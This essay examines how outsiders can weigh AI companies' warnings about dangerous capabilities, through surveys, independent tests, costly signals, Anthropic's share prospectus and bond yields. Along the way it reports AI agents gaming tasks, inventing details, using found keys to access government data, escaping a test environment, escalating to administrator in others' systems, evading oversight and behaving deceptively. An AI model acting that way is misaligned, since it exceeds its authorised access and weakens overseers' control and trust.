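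AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only worried people by leaving risk out of its invitation and paying respondents. The best check came from researchers who said they had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or something like it was 5%, the same as the whole group's, so especially worried respondents did not produce the headline figure. But the match is also a problem for the private-information argument, because it suggests that the estimate does not come from close inspection.

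Stated probabilities often rest on little evidence. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha said that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% looked like a subjective guess with no calculation anyone could check. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known people in and around the field, ranging from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates would not differ by a factor of ten thousand if they were all based on the same measurement.

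The surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of its question. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that any AI advance would cause human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it, even though the broader question includes that cause. In a different study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this effect would hold up widely, since it knows of only one such result. Still, a figure like 10% is best read as a sign that respondents take the risk seriously, rather than as a precise probability.

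### Ten warnings or one

When many people give the same warning, the strength of the evidence depends on whether each of them learned something separately. Suppose that ten people warn of a capability and that each warning, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely if the capability is real as if it is not. If the warnings are independent, the ratios multiply to about 58 (1.5^10). If nine of the people are repeating the first, and would have done so whether or not the capability was real, each repetition has a ratio of 1 and the total stays at 1.5.

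| What the ten warnings rest on | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the capability is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate observations | About 58 | 96% |
| Three separate observations, which the others repeat | About 3.4 | 59% |
| One observation, which the others repeat | 1.5 | 39% |

Within two days of Coxon's post, Zeteo had listed nine experts giving warnings, and staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had joined in. His post prompted them to speak, but that alone doesn't mean they were just repeating him, because people at different companies see different unreleased models. But they also read much of the same research and move between the same employers, as Coxon did when he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their warnings probably belong near the middle row.

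The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* need the same discount, because the signers endorsed a single text and many of them work on the same models. If each signature counted as an independent warning with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would have more than 200 digits, which is more certainty than anyone should have about anything. The dependence is clearer in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Those models learned from heavily overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are closer to one summary of that writing than to 241 separate opinions.

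Anthropic and OpenAI came much nearer to offering two witnesses in December 2026, because each had found its encryption weaknesses separately.

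## The view that attention settles nothing and only tests do

Some evaluators, security engineers and academics think that giving an AI system a task and recording what happens is a better way to find out what it can do than deciding whom to believe. Two separate findings are better evidence than a thousand signatures on one letter, but weighing them still means deciding whom to believe. On this view, alarm and dismissal are both poor substitutes for measurement. A frightened employee or an unimpressed critic may be right, but nobody can tell which until somebody runs the test.

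Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who study how to evaluate AI, are among the most prominent people to hold this view. In November 2026 they helped found STABL, a research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to "empirically test claims" about it. They think AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" their papers. The three plan to repeat the test as models improve.

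People who hold this view don't trust every test. Kapoor, in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy*, complains that evaluations "fail to measure what matters" and that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) reward shortcuts.

Security engineers have reason to want tests, because they must decide what to defend against. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) told security architects to look past the marketing of Claude Mythos Preview and turned to the evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. He was writing for a part of Airbus that sells security services, so he wasn't neutral either. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists reports by the internet company Cloudflare and the security firm XBOW, which both tried the model themselves.

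Not every claim about AI can be tested this way. In a July talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, which is a claim about significance rather than capability.

### What makes a test informative

If a company announces that its new model can break into computers, almost nothing could prove the claim wrong, because some computers have passwords that are very easy to guess. The company could instead claim that, given the source code of ten programs it has not seen before, the model will produce a working attack on at least three, within a day each and without human help. If the model managed only two, that claim would be false. The company should write the claim down before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to describe whatever the model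 did as what it was supposed to do.

Stating a claim precisely makes it easier to notice when someone stretches a narrow result into a broad one. Thais gives the example of saying that a model understands language when it has scored well on a multiple-choice test. In a more recent case, in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Claude's could compile the core of the Linux operating system, yet users complained that it failed on programs as basic as "hello world", the first program that beginners write. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, think people disagreed so sharply about such projects partly because nobody had specified what they were measuring. The compiler was very impressive as evidence that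 agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less impressive as software for other people to use.

A result also needs something to compare it with. Twenty flaws found by a model in a program are less alarming if a free scanner finds eighteen of them in the same code. Comparisons with existing tools, earlier models and skilled people can show when an old ability is being presented as new. Newport made this kind of comparison in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, where he wrote that some early outside testing made Mythos Preview look like the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. Further tests could overturn that claim. Comparisons can also weaken sceptics' arguments, since a list of a model's mistakes means little without a count of the mistakes people make on the same task.

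Testers also have to separate the model's work from that of the people guiding it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when left alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only the success would have credited the agent with its supervisors' judgment.

The number of flaws a model finds can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports 200 flaws in a web browser and 20 of them are real. An announcement that it had found 20 flaws would be true, but its false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real, would be 90%. If each report takes an engineer an hour to check, engineers would spend ten hours of skilled work for each real flaw. Counting false positives catches this kind of exaggeration. The tester should also include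 some known flaws to measure how many the tool misses, because a tool can achieve a very low false-positive rate by reporting only the one flaw most likely to be real.

The test tasks must not appear in the model's training data, or the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test.

It matters who runs a test, because that person chooses which attempts to report. Thais recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, to support exaggerated marketing claims. A company can also report selectively without saying anything false, for example by running a test forty times and publishing only the best run. A tester with no stake in the result has no reason to do this, and may look for faults that the company would rather not find. Thais's example is *Gender Shades*,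 in which the outside researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition. She considers the study essential in pushing the companies to make their systems safer. Outside testers can have a stake in the result too, as a critic with a reputation for scepticism does.

A success can be real and still be too rare or too expensive to matter. The useful figure is:

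cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If each attempt costs $50 to run and $100 to check, and one in forty works, then each success costs $6,000 on average. Announcing only the $50 would understate the cost by a factor of 120. Headline prices for AI work therefore need as much checking as headline scores. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one such price to argue for independent evaluation.

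Results in real use show whether a product that scores well is also useful. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI-written fixes pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, but the software's maintainers would reject them. Thais notes that a tool trained to spot disease in one hospital's images may not work in another hospital. Users also do things that test designers didn't plan for. When Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small shop, staff at the Wall Street Journal tricked it into giving everything away.

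Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. Agents have failed web tasks because they ran into puzzles meant to keep out bots, which were unrelated to the ability being tested. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks usually measures average performance on a small budget, while people who warn about a system are often describing the best it can do with plenty of money and a person to clear away incidental obstacles. A low average score doesn't refute such a warning because it measures something else.

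### One test from start to finish

Kapoor and colleagues put their advice into practice in a project called CRUX, whose 17 members have a range of expectations about AI's future. The team asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Earlier tests had looked closely at whether agents can write code, so the team was more interested in whether this one could handle the forms, certificates and review process. Success or failure would be clear, because Apple would either accept the app or reject it.

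After two practice runs that did not involve Apple's review system, the team started the real test. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count any unnecessary help it needed. In 45 minutes it wrote an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The team had to help once, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team did not notice at the time. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

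The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Someone could truthfully cite the $1,000 to play down the result, as the amount AI spent on one trivial app, or the $25 to raise the alarm. The lower figure is more relevant to a spammer planning thousands of apps, because the agent could check far less often. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would have to do that only once.

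The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, so this was also an alarm, but it came with a record of what the agent had done. Still, there was only one run, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and nobody gave a skilled person the same job for comparison.

### Access, delay and artificial tasks

The company that makes a model decides who can test it before release. Thais observed in 2024 that outsiders often have to check companies' claims without the access they need. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to provide access before release, along with a "safe harbor" that protects testers whose work might break the terms of service. Companies can refuse to provide either unless a law requires it.

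Newport says people should, at least at first, almost entirely discount what AI companies say about themselves. This would give companies a reason to let outsiders test their models, but it goes too far as a rule about what to believe. A company might refuse outside testing whether its model is disappointing or dangerous, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of which it is.

Tests also go out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May 2026, a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, a newer version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. This matters for policy because many companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability, and they need accurate tests to know when that happens. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy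 warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

Delay weakens negative results more than positive ones. A model that has done something under fair conditions can do it, and later models probably can too. If it has failed, the next release may succeed, or somebody may find a better way to instruct the same model. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, so one that fails may not have tried. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds has demonstrated the ability whether or not it knew about the test. Tests are therefore better at showing that a capability exists than at ruling it out, and a sceptic who cites a failed test should say which model failed and when.

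Benchmark tasks can also be easier than real work because they come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and real work often has neither. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough to test is also precise enough to train for. The precision needed to prove a claim wrong therefore also makes a high score easier to produce.

They recommend adding tests in real settings, like the one with the App Store. Nobody can repeat such tests exactly, judging the results may take an expert, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. The tests are useful for finding out whether something is possible at all, but poor for ranking models.

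### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Sometimes publishing the evidence for a warning could cause the harm that the warning is about. This was not a problem for Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), because neither of the two attacks it described affected any system in use. Anthropic's researchers had found both using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

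The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK was extremely easy to check, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see that it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, so it was harder to check. A computer can verify a proof of such a result, but human experts may still have to check that it proves the right statement. HAWK's designers, who had every reason to look for a mistake, withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

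On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. The companies restricted access to the findings, consulted the US government on what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, according to their joint statement on Anthropic's website. If companies generally behave this way, outsiders will tend to be able to check only the least important results.

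Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed part of the story. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that there had been a discovery, that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He declined to name them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. By 6 December the public record looked like this:

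| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a new weakness in cryptography now in use? | Yes, according to the NCSC |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | No official answer |
| Does it break them or only weaken them? | No official answer |
| Who found it? | Anthropic and OpenAI say that each found weaknesses separately; the NCSC referred the question to the NSA |
| How much of the work did AI do? | No details |
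| How many attempts did it take, and at what cost? | No details |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No, according to the NCSC and both companies |

The public can conclude that the weakness is real because the NCSC confirmed it. The agency does not sell AI, and Whitehouse was not trying to frighten anyone. He said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

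The NCSC did have its own interest, because it wants organisations to replace their most important encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the agency's deadlines "aren't optional". The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warned that cryptography was developing faster than usual. Whitehouse also said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public cannot tell whether British cryptographers repeated the work or relied on what the Americans told them, so the British and American statements should not count as two fully independent checks.

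The confirmation is much weaker evidence about AI, because it concerns a piece of mathematics. Whitehouse could have called the discovery new and valid whether a model found the weakness overnight from a one-line instruction or a team of cryptographers spent months on it with a model as an assistant. He also spoke of a single discovery, so it is unclear whether the two companies found the same thing.

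There is still good reason to think the models contributed a great deal. The weaknesses had always been there for human experts to find, but both companies made their finds while testing new models. Anthropic's published work on HAWK had already shown that an earlier model could help with this kind of research. But this reasoning relies on the companies' account and record, not on anything the NCSC confirmed.

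The word "valid" also left unclear how serious the weakness was, so people guessed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of these guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and suggested assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common family of encryption, was affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might be good enough for now. Johnson reported online speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

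A company can in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it has a secret result without revealing it. The company answers a series of challenges from a checker, and each correct answer makes it less likely that the company is bluffing. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes how Google tried this in March 2026. Google said it had an algorithm that would let a quantum computer with 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of quantum information, break a form of elliptic curve encryption. Experts had thought this would take at least 20 times as many qubits.

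A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that the method in Google's first attempt could also "prove" false claims, such as that a quantum computer could break the encryption without a kind of logical operation that the algorithm needs. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Outsiders could at least examine Google's evidence and find the mistake, while only a small group could check the December findings.

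A zero-knowledge proof would have helped only partly in December. Such a proof has to prove a stated claim, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to reveal at least roughly what they could break, which they and the US government had decided to keep secret. The proof would have shown that the companies had an attack, but not how much of the work their models had done.

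## Whether warnings cost the companies that give them

Outsiders who cannot check a warning can still ask what it cost whoever gave it. A company that loses money by raising an alarm has less reason to invent one than a company that profits from it. This test is sensible, but economists who have studied the problem since the 1970s say that expense alone is not enough to make a warning credible.

### When a cost counts as evidence

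In 1973 the economist Michael Spence considered how employers can identify able workers when they cannot observe ability directly. He showed that a degree can signal ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. For them the extra effort outweighs the higher wage, so they don't get a degree, and employers can infer ability from having one. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is convincing because someone whose claim was false would lose more than they gained by sending it.

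In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, in which an informed person sends a message that costs nothing whether or not it is true. How much information the message can carry depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. Passengers believe a pilot who tells them to fasten their seat belts, because the pilot also wants a safe flight. If the interests are too far apart, the listener should ignore the message. An AI company shares the public's interest in staying alive, but it also has an interest in its own valuation that the public does not share.

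Suppose two companies each warn that their new model can break into well-defended networks, but only one has such a model. Suppose also that either company would gain $100 million if investors believed its warning.

| What the company does to back up its warning | Cost if the model is real | Cost if it is not | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an essay | $0 | $0 | Both |
| Pauses work for a month | $60 million | $60 million | Both |
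| Lets outsiders test the model | $20 million | $170 million | Only the company with the real model |

The test costs each company $20 million in staff time. The company without a real model also loses $150 million of business when the testers find nothing. It would end up $70 million worse off, so it refuses. In general, a warning separates true claims from false ones only if:

cost if the claim is true < gain if people believe it < cost if the claim is false

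The pause fails this condition, although it costs the honest company three times as much as the test does. Real pauses may be even poorer evidence of capability, because a company loses many sales by delaying an excellent model but very few by delaying a disappointing one.

### From Coxon's resignation to Anthropic's listing

The warnings of September 2026 followed a summer of accidents. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI first stopped training its newest models in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI gave a further reason for caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, saying that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety rules. Heath (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down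 Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which was both a warning and a claim of capability. The company now believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

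On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

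Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The Hugging Face incident also worried him. He thought a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

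- Each company admits independent evaluators and gives them the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. By then he and Amodei were both describing their own models as dangerous and asking for regulation and independent tests before release, a rare point of agreement between them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He had agreed that week with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reported him saying that the United States would not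 be "putting on brakes".

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they used developer keys they had found to access Department of Education data, though they gathered only information that was already public. Hours later the company announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. It had also just dealt with a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent got out of its test environment through a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

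Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October and warned in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In November Amodei followed his September essay with proposals for legislation. The share sale raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press called it the biggest on record. The shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% that day.

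### What each of them gave up

The table below sorts these acts by how well they separate true claims about capability from false ones. The dispute with the Pentagon began earlier in the year.

| Act | What it cost | Would it have cost more if the capability were not real? |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and speeches by Amodei and Altman | Little | Only if somebody later tested the claims |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model | Training time and delayed sales | No, probably less |
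| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Federal business and a long court case | No, probably less |
| Coxon's resignation | His job and unvested shares | No |
| Admitting independent evaluators | Secrecy and staff time | Yes, if the evaluators can report what they find |
| Statements of fact in the share prospectus | Possible lawsuits | Yes |

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay six before they own any, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. How much he gave up is unclear, but the company listed at a value of roughly $1.75 trillion ten weeks later. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably already owned their shares.

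He did keep his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and they might gain from anything that makes AI look powerful. But he attacked OpenAI by name and wanted development paused, so he probably wasn't trying to raise its share price. The evidence that he was sincere is about as strong as an outsider could ask for. His sacrifice is weaker evidence for his predictions, because he would have given up the same shares even if they were wrong. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he left because of what he thought competition would lead to next.

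Amodei promised in his essay that Anthropic would admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but his second step needed the whole industry and his third needed governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable aim, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But because Anthropic would give up so little under such a proposal, making it is weak evidence of sincerity, even if the proposal is right.

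A warning that carries no penalty for the speaker can still be informative if the speaker gives such warnings selectively. Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. His call for a pause in 2026 was a change of mind, which is more informative than a routine alarm. But it came shortly before his company sold shares, so it is consistent with both main views of the warnings.

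The promise about evaluators most closely matches the outside test in the invented example. The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. A company that was making up its incidents or its models' abilities would take a serious risk by letting them in. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some had started work by November. The strength of this signal will depend on whether they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

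In the same essay Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. That may well be true, but readers need amounts to weigh it. 北京商报 reported more concretely that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended some non-essential training after its own models got into outside systems. Those engineers could otherwise have been building things to sell. But most companies would reassign staff after a string of security failures, whether or not they thought AI endangered humanity.

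It is hard to tell how much OpenAI lost by pausing, for the same reason. The company lost training time, and it decided to abandon the run in which the September escape occurred and start a new one. But 北京商报 also reported that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers carried on as normal, so revenue continued. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the pause, which had become part of the company's case that it could be trusted.

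Shelving a finished model looks like a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a release it had already planned. But the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Customers don't want an agent like that either, so some of the apparent sacrifice may have been ordinary quality control.

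OpenAI rated its Astra model a critical danger, but the warning doesn't appear to have driven customers away. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, partly because "Astra was impressive" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic had accepted the risk of losing sales in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

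Political retaliation could have hurt the companies that gave warnings, but the warnings themselves seem to have provoked little of it. Trump's remark was rude, and his adviser David Sacks blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but neither imposed a penalty. By November, according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

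Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon hurt the company much more. In February Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

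But the government was punishing Anthropic for its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not for saying that AI is dangerous. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle. It also suggests that the Pentagon, as a customer, judged the product capable enough to fight over, independently of anyone's alarm about AI.

### What Anthropic told its investors

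A share prospectus is useful in this dispute because it is both a sales pitch and a legal disclosure. If a company talks about extinction mainly to impress investors, we would expect it to feature that talk prominently when asking them for money. If its leaders believe what they say, we would expect them to tell buyers plainly how bad things could get. People who trust only tests would skip the general language and look for specific claims that could be proved wrong.

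Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, by Nolan's count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of such filings. Anthropic warned of extinction, and also that its models were getting better at evading oversight and that some had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

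Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. It mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The two readings differ because they start from different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with a typical company's, but restrained compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the key passage in the prospectus, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". According to the passage, AI systems could pose such a risk if people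 developed and used them without proper safeguards. This wording does not reveal that Amodei is one of the people concerned.

Anthropic opened its prospectus with the benefits of AI and left extinction to the risk section. It described AI as among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and wrote of curing major diseases and faster economic growth. This counts against the strongest version of the argument that warnings are advertising, since the company pitched investors on progress. A defender of that argument could answer that the press had already spread the frightening message for free in September, so Anthropic didn't need to repeat it in its pitch.

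Anthropic's prospectus is equally awkward for the view that insiders are simply reporting what they see. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus depends on this process, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Both statements could be sincere, because a company may fear a race and still believe it has to win. But someone who read only the September essay would have had a different idea of the company's plans.

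### How legal liability changes the meaning

American investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates an important fact or leaves one out. A company may have to pay heavily if it fails to mention a danger that then loses its investors money, but it has little to worry about if it lists a danger that never arrives. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, so a listed risk is weak evidence that the company expects it.

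Length is weak evidence too. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as the one Facebook's parent, Meta, published when it went public. But the prospectus of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400 words of risks, according to the figures Mills published. Much of Anthropic's section covers matters unrelated to dangerous AI, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars the company has promised to spend on computing.

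Liability matters more where a company describes something that has already happened, because it can face liability for inventing a fact or for presenting one as a mere possibility. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica affair, Facebook paid $100 million to settle a charge by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had told investors users' data "may" be misused when it knew this had already happened.

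Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had named three in July, ABC News reported. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

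Anthropic also stated that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic had invented this to make its product look powerful, it would be deceiving investors about what they were buying. The statement is therefore much better evidence of capability than Amodei's forecasts, though it is less frightening. But it still rests on Anthropic's own tests, and a phrase like "meaningful assistance" can be interpreted broadly.

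### Whether the warnings frightened investors

The warnings would have cost the companies money if investors had fled. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* asked people in finance whether they cared about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, replied, "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was just what a company wants when it is about to sell shares.

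Warnings can make commercial sense, because if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared the talk of doom would backfire by prompting the government to take a stake in an AI company, which would dilute the other shareholders. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

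These few interviews give some support to the claim that fear is good for business, but they don't show that investors think the warnings are false. An investor could believe everything in Coxon's post and still buy AI shares. Suppose an investor believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Selling AI shares to buy gold offers no protection, because the investor would die in that case whichever they owned. The choice therefore depends on the other 90% of futures, and in many of those AI is powerful and the companies that make it are rich.

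Warnings about the economy have moved share prices, though mostly those of other companies. In February 2026 a 7,000-word essay that spread widely online imagined companies rushing to replace workers with AI tools that soon become cheap and interchangeable themselves. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, which the essay mentioned, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*. IBM's shares fell 13% that week after Anthropic announced a tool for dealing with old computer code.

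Investors can act on such a warning by selling shares in a payments company and buying something else. The share price falls show that some investors took the idea of disruption seriously for at least a few days, but not that the essay was right. The essay described a hypothetical future, and the IBM case suggests that traders were already nervous about AI for other reasons.

*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) is a more systematic study of days when AI companies' shares all moved unusually sharply but the rest of the market did not. It found that these shocks coincided with acquisitions, new products, new versions and announcements about regulation. Warnings are not among the events it lists, which fits the interviews. But the study started with the shocks and then looked for their causes, so it did not test what happens after a warning.

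### Why bond yields cannot tell hope from fear

Government bonds might be a better guide than shares, because bond prices do not depend on which AI company wins. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) reasoned in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if investors expect AI to transform the economy or end the world, this should affect the yields on long-term US Treasury bonds.

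In their model, the yield on a risk-free bond that pays out in one year is:

1 + yield = 1 ÷ (β × P × M)

Here β measures how much people value next year compared with this year. P is the probability that money still matters when the bond pays out. M is how much people expect an extra dollar to be worth to them then, compared with now. If people think they will be richer next year, an extra dollar will mean less to them, so M falls and the yield rises. If they become less certain how rich they will be, a safe dollar becomes more attractive, so M and the bond's price rise and the yield falls.

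The problem is P. Money stops mattering if everyone is dead or if AI makes everything so abundant that nobody needs savings. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss". A bond is useless to its owner in both cases, so investors demand a higher return for holding it. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, starting from a yield of 3%.

| What investors come to believe | New one-year yield |
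|---|---|
| There is a 1% chance of extinction within the year | 4.04% |
| There is a 1% chance of unlimited abundance within the year | 4.04% |
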